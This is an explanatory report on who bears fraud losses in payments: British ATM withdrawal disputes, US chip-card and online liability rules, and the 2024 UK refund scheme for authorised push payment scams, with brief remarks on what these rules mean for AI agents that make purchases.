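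Customers who disputed withdrawals could be prosecuted. John Munden, a Cambridgeshire policeman, came home from holiday to an empty account and queried six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception. Evidence at the trial showed that the bank had no security management function, changed its live software as often as twice a week, and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The magistrates convicted him in February 1994. He won his appeal after the bank refused to let a defence expert examine its systems.

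In August 1992 lawyers prepared a group action against seven banks and building societies. *Banks face legal challenge over cash card fraud* (Watts, 1992) reports that the barrister Alistair Kelman had entered more than 400 cases in a database to look for patterns across banks. Linking the cases also helped secure legal aid, since most of the claims were for less than £1,000. By July 1993 the solicitors had more than 1,100 clients and over £1 million in disputed withdrawals, according to The Independent's *Legal action against banks* (1993).

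The group eventually grew to about 2,000 customers. The banks defeated the group's action by arguing that the facts of each case were different, which split it into small claims that few customers could pursue alone. The losses were large in total but small for each victim, so they put little pressure on the banks, as in Shavell's example of a lawsuit that costs more than the harm.

### What went wrong inside the banks

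Anderson worked as an expert for the claimants. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements, searched the literature, and drew on his experience of designing cryptographic equipment for financial companies. He found that most thefts exploited simple mistakes and poor management, rather than the skilled code-breaking that the designers of cash machines had worried about. He also found that only two of the more technical weaknesses he described had led to losses.

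In Hastings, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's software omitted items from mailed statements if they had already appeared on a cash machine statement, so the clerk could hide the thefts by requesting statements at a cash machine. When the customer complained, the bank did not believe her. It learned the truth only because the clerk confessed.

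Other failures were just as basic. A programming error at one small institution gave every customer the same PIN. At another bank, losses rose tenfold after a manager abolished strict controls on unissued cards and PINs to cut costs. Thefts from the post accounted for an estimated 30% of British payment card losses, yet Anderson's bank posted him two cards and their PINs just after intruders had gone through the mail in his building.

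Anderson described two ways that dismissing complaints made fraud worse. Dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught, and without central records of complaints, banks could not see patterns. Theft by staff at a local branch would produce disputed withdrawals near the customer's home, but English banks took such withdrawals as a sign of the customer's negligence, arguing that a computer fault would produce them all over the country.

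Even the error rate was uncertain. In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two cash machine transactions a day, out of three million. As the litigation went on, the admitted rate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000 and finally 1 in 34,000, or almost 90 a day. Anderson's best guess was 1 in 10,000, or 300 a day.

One fraud allows a rough comparison of how banks in the two countries responded. A dismissed technician in New York watched customers type their PINs, collected their discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. He stole more than $80,000 before the bank sent large numbers of security staff to the area and caught him. Several years later, two men in England used the same trick. The bank that suffered most did not stop printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson had demonstrated the fraud on television.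 This fits his argument, but the trick still worked in the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-1990s, so some American banks had not learned from it either.

### Which banks spent more?

Anderson found that British banks used one important kind of security equipment more than American banks did, even though American banks bore more liability for fraud. This suggests that liability does not simply make banks spend more on security. The equipment, called a hardware security module, is a locked computer that handles PINs and secret keys so that the bank's own programmers never see them. By 1994 British banks and building societies used these modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. At least 1,000 American banks did their own processing, but salesmen told Anderson that only 300 processing centres had installed the modules by late 1990.

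He concluded that British banks bought them largely so they could cite them in disputes. American banks could gain only the security benefit, which was small if most thefts involved no code-breaking. In riskier places such as New York and Los Angeles, they used cameras to resolve disputes. The accident model would predict this.

In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the lower American spending puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the explanation. On this view, British banks became lazy and careless because the law protected them from losses, and an epidemic of fraud followed.

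The theory could have explained either result. If American banks had spent more, that too would have looked like the effect of liability. A proper test needs figures for fraud itself, ideally losses per withdrawal before and after a change in the rules. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* repeats the claim that British banks had higher fraud losses per head, but gives no numbers. A before-and-after comparison would also be hard for the United States, because the refund rules arrived there while cash machines were still fairly new.

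Other things besides liability affected fraud. Anderson thought Italy had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5% of the money passing through its cash machines. He blamed fake machines that recorded customers' PINs, and because most Italian machines worked offline, criminals could use many copies of one card at the same time. In many countries, losses stayed low for years simply because organised criminals had not yet taken an interest. Anderson's sample may also exaggerate the contrast between Britain and America. He gathered many of his cases from customers in dispute with British banks, and an American who had received a refund would have had little reason to join a lawsuit or talk to an expert.

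Losses also differed greatly between banks under the same law. Anderson's later *Closing the Phishing Hole* reports that one British bank suffered £30 million of the country's £35 million in losses from phishing (fake emails and websites that steal passwords) in 2006. Investigators told Anderson that criminals chose this bank because it had weak internal controls and recovered only about 60% of stolen money, compared with 75–95% at its competitors. He heard of a similar pattern in the United States but had no hard figures.

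In a more recent test, Moore divided the losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center into those that banks and other intermediaries usually bear, such as card fraud and phishing, and those that victims usually bear, such as fake invoices and investment scams. Between 2021 and 2023, the first group fell from $915 million to $628 million, while the second rose from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion. Moore concludes that banks manage fraud fairly well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals have moved to crimes where banks do not pay.

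His figures are consistent with that, but they do not isolate the effect of liability. Victims who get a refund have less reason to report a loss to the FBI. The second group is also mostly scams in which victims send the money themselves, which may be harder to stop whoever is liable.

The British cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that banks often failed to investigate complaints they could dismiss, and so missed thefts by their staff and faults in their software. Having to refund every complaint would have given them a reason to find out what had happened. The company behind an AI agent could likewise fail to notice that the agent had been hijacked if it can blame each odd payment on the user.

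### Did protected customers become careless?

British bankers told Anderson that American-style refunds would bring an avalanche of false claims. A 1991 American estimate put the average cost of such claims at only about $15,000 per bank per year. This is good evidence against an avalanche, though the estimate may leave out false claims that banks didn't detect.

That figure is also weak evidence about carelessness, because it leaves out losses by customers who keep the PIN with the card, lose both and truthfully report the theft. There seems to be no direct evidence, such as a comparison of how often protected and unprotected customers wrote down their PINs. Any effect of refunds on carelessness may be modest, since American customers can still lose $50 or $500.

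Making customers liable also does little good if they don't know what care to take. In *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement*, Becker, Hutchings and colleagues examined 30 bank contracts from 25 countries and found most of them too vague to understand. Many banks let customers write down a disguised PIN if they kept it away from the card, but a fifth banned writing it down. The 2008 British Banking Code made customers liable if they had acted "without reasonable care". In a survey reported in Virus Bulletin's *Users divided about customer liability for online fraud losses* (2008), some respondents feared that no anti-virus software would ever be good enough for their bank, although a spokesman for the banks thought they were reading too much into the code.

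Some banks gave customers bad security advice. In 1992 one suggested that customers hide their PIN in a grid of letters, as a four-letter word among random letters, and keep the grid beside the card. Anderson calculated that only about two dozen words could be made from such a grid, so a thief with three attempts would have about a 1 in 8 chance of success, instead of 1 in 3,333 without the grid.

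### Chip and PIN as evidence against the customer

Criminals could copy a magnetic strip with cheap equipment, so between 2003 and 2005 British banks moved to cards with a chip, which was much harder to copy and which customers used with a PIN. Banks could then argue more convincingly in disputes that nobody could have copied the card, so a payment with the correct PIN must have come from the customer or from someone the customer had allowed to learn it.

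Norwegian banks had already used this argument in the early 1990s, after spending millions on chip cards. Thieves took cards from university offices in Trondheim and used them in local shops and cash machines, although the owners were certain that nobody else knew their PINs. The card's limits should have stopped one thief at 11,000 kroner, but the bank's system failed to enforce them and he obtained 18,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and still refused to pay the rest.

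An English county court accepted a version of the banks' argument in 2009, in a dispute over eight withdrawals totalling £2,100. The judge relied partly on there being no known successful attack on such withdrawals, and partly on the circumstances, including that the customer regularly used the cash machines involved. The bank had destroyed the most detailed records after 180 days, by which time the dispute had begun. The judge warned that another court might hold this against a bank.

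In 2010 Cambridge researchers, including Anderson, found that a thief could use a stolen chip card in a shop without knowing its PIN. The thief places a small device between the card and the shop's terminal, then types any four digits. The device sends the terminal a message that the PIN is correct, while the card processes the sale as one confirmed by signature. Anderson lists the attack among his group's work in *The Bank Fraud Resource Page*.

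After that, a shop's record of a correct PIN no longer proved that the buyer had known it. The attack did not work at British cash machines, where the bank checked the PIN itself, so it did not directly undermine the 2009 judgment. But it showed the risk of concluding that no attack existed because none was known.

A real mistake by the customer could also excuse mistakes by the bank. Financial Cryptography's *Why Dispute Resolution is hard* (2014), a blog post highly critical of banks, discusses *Rahman v Barclays*. A fraudster tricked Rahman into handing over his card and PIN, then made large payments. Before approving one, the bank asked security questions and accepted wrong answers. Both the trial judge and the appeal judge held that Rahman's failure to protect the card relieved the bank of its duty to check.

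In the previous section's invoice example, a similar rule made users bear the loss if they kept no list of approved payees. That rule worked because users could reliably keep a list. But even careful people sometimes fall for a good deception, and if one mistake makes them bear the whole loss, the bank has little reason to check what happens next.

British law now requires more of banks. In one published case, the Financial Ombudsman Service ordered a bank to refund two disputed transactions because the bank had not shown that the customer was grossly negligent with her card or PIN. The ombudsman accepted her version of events even though only a few people could have made the transactions.

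### A different rule for American businesses

Regulation E protects only consumers. A company's bank transfers are covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted. The bank and the business agree on a security procedure, such as passwords combined with one-time codes. If a criminal sends a payment order in the business's name, the business usually bears the loss, as long as the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. Otherwise the bank must refund the business.

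Whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends on the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. The bank is also protected if the business turned down a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to accept the risk of a weaker one. A business can still recover its money by proving that the criminal did not get in through the business's staff or systems, but that is hard when the theft began with a virus on an office computer.

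Article 4A therefore resembles the rule in the invoice example that makes the deployer pay if it had no filter and the user pay otherwise. Two appeals show what courts required of each side.

In *Patco v People's United*, criminals sent about $589,000 from a Maine construction company's account in May 2009. The bank blocked or recovered some of it, leaving a loss of about $345,000. The bank's software had marked the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank reviewed the warnings or called the company.

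The bank had also lowered the amount that triggered its security questions from $100,000 to $1. O'Neill's *Cyber Thieves Compromise Online Banking System* describes an unnamed case with matching facts, in which none of the company's transfers triggered the questions before the change and all of them did afterwards. Employees then had to type the answers often, which gave any spying software on their computers many chances to record them. In 2012 the appeal court held that the bank's procedure, taken as a whole, was not commercially reasonable. It left open whether Patco had failed to meet any duties of its own, and the two sides later settled.

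The bank won in *Choice Escrow v BancorpSouth*. In March 2010 criminals sent $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company. The bank had offered the company a system in which one employee enters a payment and a second approves it. Choice Escrow turned it down twice, partly because it often had only one person in the office who could make payments. In 2014 the appeal court found that the system would have been reasonable for this customer, so the company bore the loss.

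Both courts used guidance from American banking regulators to help judge what was reasonable. When the regulators updated that guidance, Fryzel (2011) asked in *The FFIEC's Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* whether it would become the new legal minimum. With a published standard, banks know what they must do to avoid liability, but they have less reason to go further when criminals change their methods.

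Court rulings update such a standard slowly. The two decisions came three and four years after the thefts. Each company pursued its case only because it had lost enough to justify a long lawsuit.

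## What happened when card networks moved fraud losses to merchants?

To get American shops to accept chip cards, card networks chose a much simpler liability test than whether security was commercially reasonable. From 1 October 2015, the merchant generally bore the loss if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips. Before then, the issuer had usually borne it.

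Counterfeit fraud fell substantially over the next few years, while online fraud rose. The liability shift probably contributed to both changes, but several other things happened at the same time.

### Who pays under the chip rule

A magnetic strip is easy to counterfeit because it holds the same data every time a customer swipes it. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a code stolen from one purchase is useless for the next. American chip cards also kept a strip so they would work at old terminals, and thieves could still copy the strip.

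Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, a guide for merchants, sets out who pays for a counterfeit payment in a shop. (EMV, the name of the chip standard, stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa.)

| Customer's card | Merchant's terminal | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strip only | Strip only | Issuer |
| Strip only | Chip | Issuer |
| Chip | Strip only | Merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer |

If an issuer provides chip cards, merchants with old terminals bear the losses from counterfeit versions of those cards. A merchant can shift future losses back to the issuer by upgrading. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, describe this as strict liability for the issuer with a defence of contributory negligence, one of the two rules that led both sides to take care in the invoice example. Liability is also easy to determine, because the payment record shows whether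 the terminal read a chip.

Visa's rule covered only counterfeit cards. A chip does not stop a thief who has the real card unless the thief also needs a PIN, and American credit card customers usually signed instead. Mastercard, American Express and Discover also shifted fraud losses on lost and stolen cards to whichever side had the weaker protection. They treated a chip with a PIN as safer than a chip alone.

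None of this applied online. An online buyer types in the card number and nothing reads the chip, so a thief needs only the number and a few other details. Merchants were already generally liable for online fraud.

### Counterfeit fraud fell fastest at upgraded shops

In September 2015, 392,000 American merchant locations accepted chip cards. By June 2019 there were 3.7 million, or 80% of storefronts, according to Visa (2019). The number of active Visa chip cards in the country rose from 159 million to 521 million over the same period.

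Visa also published figures on how far the dollar value of counterfeit fraud had fallen since the rule began. The first row below comes from a Visa blog post that PYMNTS reported on, and the second from Visa (2018).

| Date of figures | Merchants with chip terminals | All merchants |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Down 52% | Down 14% |
| September 2018 | Down 80% | Down 48% |
| March 2019 | Down 87% | Down 62% |

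The figures for all merchants are a better guide to the effect on fraud, because a criminal with a copied card can use it at a shop with an old terminal. If the merchants with chip terminals in the first row had previously accounted for half of counterfeit fraud, a 52% fall there and a 14% fall overall would mean a 24% rise everywhere else. An early Visa comparison, which Time reported, also suggests that fraud moved to merchants without chip terminals. Counterfeit fraud fell by more than 18% at five merchants that had started to accept chips, while fraud rose by more than 11% at five that had not. However, the comparison covered only ten merchants, and Visa was promoting chips. By 2019, criminals had far fewer old terminals to move to, and the overall figure showed most of the fall seen at merchants with chip terminals.

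The Federal Reserve (2018) estimated that counterfeit fraud across the card networks fell about 13%, from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, which provides a check on Visa's early numbers.

### How much of the loss moved to merchants?

In *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) of the Federal Reserve Banks of Kansas City and Chicago studied who paid for the fraud, using data they collected from companies that process card payments for merchants. Their first sample covers a little over 20% of the country's Visa and Mastercard payments made without a PIN from October 2013 to September 2014, before the rule took effect. The second covers about 30% of such payments from October 2015 to September 2016, the rule's first year.

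Merchants' fraud loss rate for each year is the value of fraud chargebacks, excluding those they successfully contested, divided by the value of sales. Before the rule, merchants lost about 1 cent to fraud for every $100 of in-person sales. In the rule's first year, they lost about 7 cents. The increase came almost entirely from magnetic-strip payments, which cost merchants about 9 cents per $100. Payments in which a chip terminal read a chip card cost them 0.02 cents per $100.

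| Type of merchant | Fraud loss per $100 of in-person sales, before | The same, after | Share of in-person sales made by chip, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department and clothing stores | 1.4¢ | 17.2¢ | 32% |
| Grocery and drug stores | 0.5¢ | 6.7¢ | 46% |
| Restaurants | 1.0¢ | 2.6¢ | 13% |
| Travel companies | 3.3¢ | 7.3¢ | 18% |
| Fuel stations (rule not yet in force) | 1.3¢ | 5.3¢ | 1% |

Merchants with more to lose upgraded to chip terminals faster. Department stores lost 25 cents for every $100 that customers paid by magnetic stripe, while restaurants lost 3 cents. At that rate, a café taking $200,000 a year by stripe would lose $60. Cooper and Zywicki cite an estimate of $500 to $1,000 for a new terminal, so the café would need more than eight years to recover the cost of even a $500 one. A department store taking $10 million a year by stripe would lose about $25,000. Cooper and Zywicki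 argue that the networks were therefore right to let merchants decide whether to install chip terminals, because merchants know their own risks.

Merchants lost almost nothing on chip payments because the issuer bears that fraud, so merchants' losses are a poor measure of how much fraud there was. Hayashi and colleagues cite Federal Reserve figures for all in-person fraud in 2016, whoever paid for it. On credit cards, it came to 12.2 cents per $100 for chip payments and 16 cents for strip payments. On debit cards, the figures were 2.7 and 5.9 cents. Chip payments were clearly safer, but nowhere near hundreds of times safer.

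The study concludes that merchants' share of fraud losses rose significantly, but it does not calculate the share. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) puts all in-person card fraud at about 12 cents per $100 in 2015 and 9 cents in 2016. Merchants lost 1 cent per $100 before the rule and 7 cents after it, which suggests that their share rose from roughly under a tenth to well over half. The two studies cover different sets of cards, so the true shares could be quite different.

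The samples have other weaknesses. They do not come from exactly the same processors, and they include too few online purchases. These made up 7% of sampled sales in the first year and 25% in the second, when the national figure was 44%. The samples also stop after one year, when only about a quarter of in-person sales used a chip. Merchants' losses should have fallen later as more of them upgraded.

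### How much of this did the rule cause?

There was no similar country without the rule to compare with the United States. Networks announced their plans in 2011 and 2012, giving everyone about three years to prepare, and a lot happened in that time.

Hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013 and 56 million from Home Depot in 2014. The thefts gave criminals more data to put on counterfeit cards. They also alarmed customers, which gave shops and banks a reason to adopt chips regardless of who was liable. The thefts may partly explain how quickly shops and banks switched to chips, but they came too late to explain the networks' decision to shift liability.

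New cards mattered too, since a chip terminal adds no protection when a customer's card has only a magnetic stripe. Issuers had sent out many chip cards before October 2015, but the rule may have encouraged this as well, because they knew each chip card would soon shift counterfeit losses to merchants with old terminals. Chip cards and terminals made each other more useful, and these figures don't separate their contributions to the fall in fraud.

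Falling terminal prices could also have led merchants to upgrade. Cooper and Zywicki cite other estimates that run from $100 to $1,500 per terminal, a range too wide to show a trend. Some merchants presumably got a chip reader because their old terminal needed replacing.

Fuel stations are the closest thing to a comparison group. Visa originally gave them until October 2017 because pumps are harder to replace than shop terminals. The networks postponed the deadline to October 2020 and then, during the pandemic, to April 2021. In the first year that the rule applied to other merchants, only 1% of in-person sales at fuel stations used a chip. This suggests that the deadline sped up chip adoption elsewhere, although the cost of replacing pumps would have slowed stations anyway.

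Fraud losses at fuel stations also complicate the study's main result. They quadrupled without any change in liability, probably because criminals were using strip readers while they still could. At restaurants and travel companies, where liability did change, losses rose less than threefold. Hayashi and colleagues still attribute most of the overall increase to the liability change, because the total fraud rate on strip payments did not rise in the same period. That explanation is reasonable for department and grocery stores, where merchants' losses rose more than tenfold, but the case for it is weaker at restaurants and travel companies.

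Chip cards abroad had also made American fraud worse. Cooper and Zywicki's figures show that British counterfeit losses rose from £130 million in 2004 to £170 million in 2008, despite the move to chip cards, then fell to about £45 million by 2015. A likely reason for the delay is that British cards still had magnetic strips, which criminals could copy and use in countries without chips. American counterfeit losses grew from $1.65 billion in 2011 to $2.41 billion in 2013, and Cooper and Zywicki attribute part of this to criminals driven out of Europe. By the time American shops upgraded, those criminals had few large countries left to move to, so the American results may look better than they would have if the change had come earlier.

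### The merchants who could not upgrade in time

A merchant that bought a chip terminal could not use it for chip payments until it had passed certification. Many small and medium-sized merchants were still waiting for certification when the rule took effect. Hayashi and colleagues think processors may have served large merchants first. Merchants still waiting had paid for their terminals but bore the counterfeit losses anyway, while the issuers that had previously borne those losses gained from the delay.

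Once a merchant had bought its terminal and applied for certification, it could do nothing more in response to further liability. Putting some of the loss on the companies responsible for certification might have shortened the queue.

Visa gave merchants some relief. From July 2016, issuers could not charge back counterfeit payments of less than $25. From October 2016, they could charge back no more than ten counterfeit payments on any one account. Both limits lasted until April 2018.

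Two Florida retailers, the grocer Milam's Market and Grove Liquors, sued Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover in March 2016. Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks* reports that the retailers counted 220 chargebacks between October 2015 and June 2016 and blamed the new liability rule for 212 of them.

The case became a class action for hundreds of thousands of merchants. The merchants claimed that the four networks had broken antitrust law by agreeing to adopt almost identical rules in the same month. If the networks had competed, one might have offered merchants more time. Visa and Mastercard deny wrongdoing and say they acted independently, according to Payment Expert's *Visa, Mastercard agree $199.5m deal over chargeback rules* (2025).

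The networks settled for $231.7 million. Visa's share was $119.7 million, Mastercard's $79.8 million, American Express's $20 million and Discover's $12.2 million. The settlement covers chargebacks from the first two years of the rule. *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, a page by the merchants' lawyers at Robbins LLP, reports that the court gave final approval in April 2026. The court never decided whether the networks had broken the law, and merchants waited a decade for the money.

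### Fraud moved online

Gerdes and colleagues surveyed card networks for the Federal Reserve and found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, which is mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud rose, but card spending also grew, and the overall fraud rate hardly changed.

More online shopping explains only part of the increase. Remote fraud on credit cards rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 spent, and the rate on debit cards rose similarly. Some of this was probably fraud that chips had displaced, since fraud on payments without a physical card also grew by 40% to 100% in the three years after Australia, Canada and Britain adopted chips (Fortune, 2015). But American card fraud was already rising before 2015, and stolen card numbers were plentiful, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

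In Britain, this kind of fraud rose from £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Issuers and merchants then strengthened their checks, and it fell to £221 million in 2011, but it rose again to £301 million by 2013. These totals are not adjusted for the growth of online shopping, so they may understate how much the checks helped.

An AI agent that buys something for its user nearly always does so online, so the rules on checking online buyers matter much more for agents than the chip rule does.

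### Checking the buyer online

The main online equivalent of the chip rule uses 3-D Secure, which lets a merchant ask the issuer to check a buyer before the payment goes ahead. The issuer looks at information such as the buyer's device and the size of the purchase. It can approve the buyer at once, or ask for a one-time code, a fingerprint or confirmation in the bank's app. When a payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss if it had confirmed the buyer's identity, and the merchant usually bears it if the merchant had not used 3-D Secure.

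This gives the issuer, which carries out the check, a good reason to do it well. But extra steps at checkout make some honest buyers give up. The merchant then loses its profit on the sale, while the issuer loses only a small fee, so the issuer may ask for more checks than the merchant would like.

A fraud check can cost a shop more than it saves if it drives away even a few customers. Suppose an online shop sells $1 million of goods a year, makes a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales and suffers fraud at the average American rate for 2016. Fraud costs it at most about $1,900 a year. A check that stopped all of that fraud but drove away one buyer in a hundred would cost the shop $2,000 in profit, slightly more than it saved.

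Customers avoid inconvenient cards when they have an alternative. Cooper and Zywicki describe a large American issuer that gave some credit card customers chip cards that needed a PIN. Those customers made 8% fewer transactions with the cards, and the issuer began planning a return to signatures. The trial mainly covered payments in shops, so it does not measure how many people abandon an online purchase when they have to enter a code.

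The European Union made such checks compulsory for most online payments. Its second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication, which means at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the proof must also be tied to the amount and the recipient. The requirement took effect in September 2019, though regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020. Once the check is compulsory, a shop that asks for a code no longer loses customers to a rival that doesn't.

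Under the directive, a merchant or acquirer that does not accept strong authentication must also compensate the issuer for the resulting fraud. Small payments and ones that look low-risk can be exempt from authentication. A payment company can skip the check on a low-risk card payment of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no more than 13 cents per €100, and on one of up to €500 if the rate is no more than 1 cent per €100. Unlike the chip rule, which rewards a merchant for owning a particular device, this low-risk exemption rewards a low fraud rate however the company achieves it. That gives companies a reason to keep improving their defences when criminals change their methods.

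### Efficiency or bargaining power?

A small shop has little influence over a card network's liability rules. In *Private Disordering*, the law professor Levitin (2011) argued that such rules are therefore likely to be inefficient, because a card network has far too many participants for the kind of bargaining that Coase described. Instead, the most powerful party sets the rules. Losses often fall on whoever is least likely to stop using cards when the cost goes up, such as a shop whose customers mostly pay by card, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud.

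Levitin also observed that countries with almost identical card systems have different liability rules and security standards, so at least some of those rules and standards are probably not the best available.

Others have more faith in the networks. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* (Epstein and Brown, 2008) argued that companies can divide responsibility for security by contract better than regulators can. Epstein and Brown both disclosed that they had consulted for Visa. Cooper and Zywicki make a fuller case, arguing that a network benefits when its cards are more valuable to users. Fraud and slow checkouts both make cards less valuable, so the network has a reason to look for the cheapest combination of fraud and precautions, whoever takes the precautions.

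One explanation for the differences between countries is the price of phone calls. Calls were expensive in Britain, so shops often accepted a card payment hours or days before the bank saw it, and they needed a way to check the card on the spot. American shops could cheaply contact the issuer during each sale. When Britain adopted chips, its fraud rate was 14 pence per £100, while the American rate was only 5 cents per $100. This is a good explanation of why the United States adopted chips later, but it does less to explain why the same kind of loss should fall on different parties in different countries.

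The two sides disagree mainly about whether a network suffers when it treats merchants badly. Cooper and Zywicki assume, as a first approximation, that the network acts in the interest of the whole system, which is plausible if unhappy merchants can leave. If they can't, the network can move costs to them and lose very little business, as Levitin fears. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, show in a model of a monopoly card network that liability rules also change what the network charges merchants and consumers. A merchant that bears more fraud losses might therefore get some of the money back through lower fees, or might face higher fees as well.

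A dispute over PINs shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Many large American merchants wanted customers to use a PIN with their chip cards, but the networks did not require it. Cooper and Zywicki cite estimates by the research firm Aite Group that universal PINs would cost issuers and merchants more than $7 billion and prevent only 2% to 2.5% of fraud. They suspect that large merchants really wanted lower fees. On debit cards from smaller banks, merchants paid the issuer an average of about 26 cents when the customer used a PIN and 51 cents when the customer signed. But the higher fee also gave those banks a financial reason to prefer signatures.

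The chip rule itself looks fairly efficient, since it made a merchant pay only where a known precaution was missing. The networks' rollout fits Levitin's argument better, because merchants waiting for certification bore losses they could no longer prevent, and Visa's relief began nine months after the deadline.

Levitin (2015), in *Commentary*, saw problems with both private and government rule-making. He wrote that private rule-makers probably know more and respond faster, but market power distorts their decisions and they ignore harm to outsiders. For example, a data breach at one shop can cause losses at other shops and at banks that have never dealt with it. Governments can take such harm into account, but politics distorts their decisions. He thought regulators could most easily start by collecting better data on fraud losses.

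## What happened when banks had to refund customers who were tricked into paying?

In October 2024, British banks had to start refunding customers whom criminals had tricked into sending a transfer. A regulator, rather than a card network, imposed this change and paid for an independent study of its effects. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses from these authorised push payment (APP) scams were about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023. The banks' own totals rose over roughly the same period. Most of the difference, though probably not all of it, arises because Frontier and the banks date frauds differently.

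### Why the older refund rules did not help

A customer who sent money to a fake builder had consented to the payment, so the duty to refund unauthorised payments did not cover it. British payment law also treats a bank as having carried out a payment correctly if the money reaches the account number the customer gave, even if the account belongs to someone other than the person the customer meant to pay.

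In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction and has no general duty to ask whether someone has deceived the customer.

By then, many banks had joined a voluntary code that began in 2019 and committed them to refunding customers who were not at fault. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transfers. In 2023 members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to scams, according to Frontier. Other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%. But the bank that had opened the criminal's account and could see the money arrive generally paid nothing.

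### How the scheme works

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wrote the rules for Faster Payments, the system that carries most instant transfers in Britain. The Bank of England wrote similar ones for CHAPS, which carries large same-day payments. The rules protect individuals, charities and microenterprises. If one of them is tricked into sending £900 to a criminal, their bank must normally refund them within five business days. The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and it recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money.

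A customer can claim at most £85,000. A customer who loses £100,000 could get £85,000 back, with each bank paying £42,500, and would bear the other £15,000 unless their bank chose to pay more. More than 99% of refundable claims are below the cap.

Customers are expected to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank asks. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who didn't meet these expectations, but it has to show gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. It can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

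The scheme does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most payments between a customer's own accounts, or ordinary disputes about faulty goods. Customers must claim within 13 months. The business in the £900 invoice example would qualify if it were small enough and the criminal had fooled its owner, but whether fooling the owner's agent counts is a separate legal question.

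The even split between banks resembles the 50:50 rule that weakened the deployer's incentive in the invoice example. Before the scheme, a bank that had joined the code usually paid for its customers' refunds alone. At the members' average refund rate, it paid £68 for every £100 its customers lost. Now it pays only £50, even when the customer gets a full refund. In theory, these banks have slightly less reason to stop their own customers' payments to fraudsters and much more reason to look for criminals among their account holders.

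### What banks changed

Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments, and held 25 interviews with firms and others involved in fighting fraud. Since April 2023, most of these firms had improved their monitoring of outgoing payments. Many had introduced warnings tailored to the type of scam, or specialist staff who speak to customers while they are being scammed. Some had begun to hold risky payments.

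On the receiving side, firms put more effort into finding mule accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money and move it on. Some checked new customers more thoroughly, and others bought services that trace networks of these accounts.

The firms that had not joined the voluntary code made the largest changes. One told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm then built new detection models, began holding risky payments and improved its warnings. Its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. Members of the code mostly said they had sped up existing plans. They responded most clearly on mule accounts, where their liability was new. One said that without the scheme it would not have started major work on mule accounts while another large programme was under way.

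Firms therefore did the most where their liability had risen the most, as the accident model predicts. Some firms outside the code may have just been catching up, and companies have reasons to present their spending well to a regulator's evaluator. But the difference between incoming and outgoing payments within the same banks is harder to explain that way.

Publishing information about banks had much less effect. From October 2023, the regulator published figures on how well the largest banking groups prevented scams and refunded victims. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few cited them as a reason for investing. Frontier found no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers.

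Banks were also slow to cooperate. Each bank sees only part of a scam, so sharing data in real time would help all of them, but it is of little use until most take part. Small firms also face higher costs relative to the benefits, and efforts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled. Banks seldom recover much of the money once it has left, and customers' banks recovered 16% of the value of refundable claims.

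### Did scams fall or rise?

The yearly totals below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports the association's figures for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Cases | Losses | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 154,614 | £421m | 42% |
| 2021 | 195,996 | £583m | 44% |
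| 2022 | 207,372 | £485m | 59% |
| 2023 | 232,427 | £460m | 62% |
| 2024 | 231,474 | £484m | 56% |
| 2025 | 248,070 | £576m | 61% |
| First half of 2026 | 138,345 | £316m | 65% |

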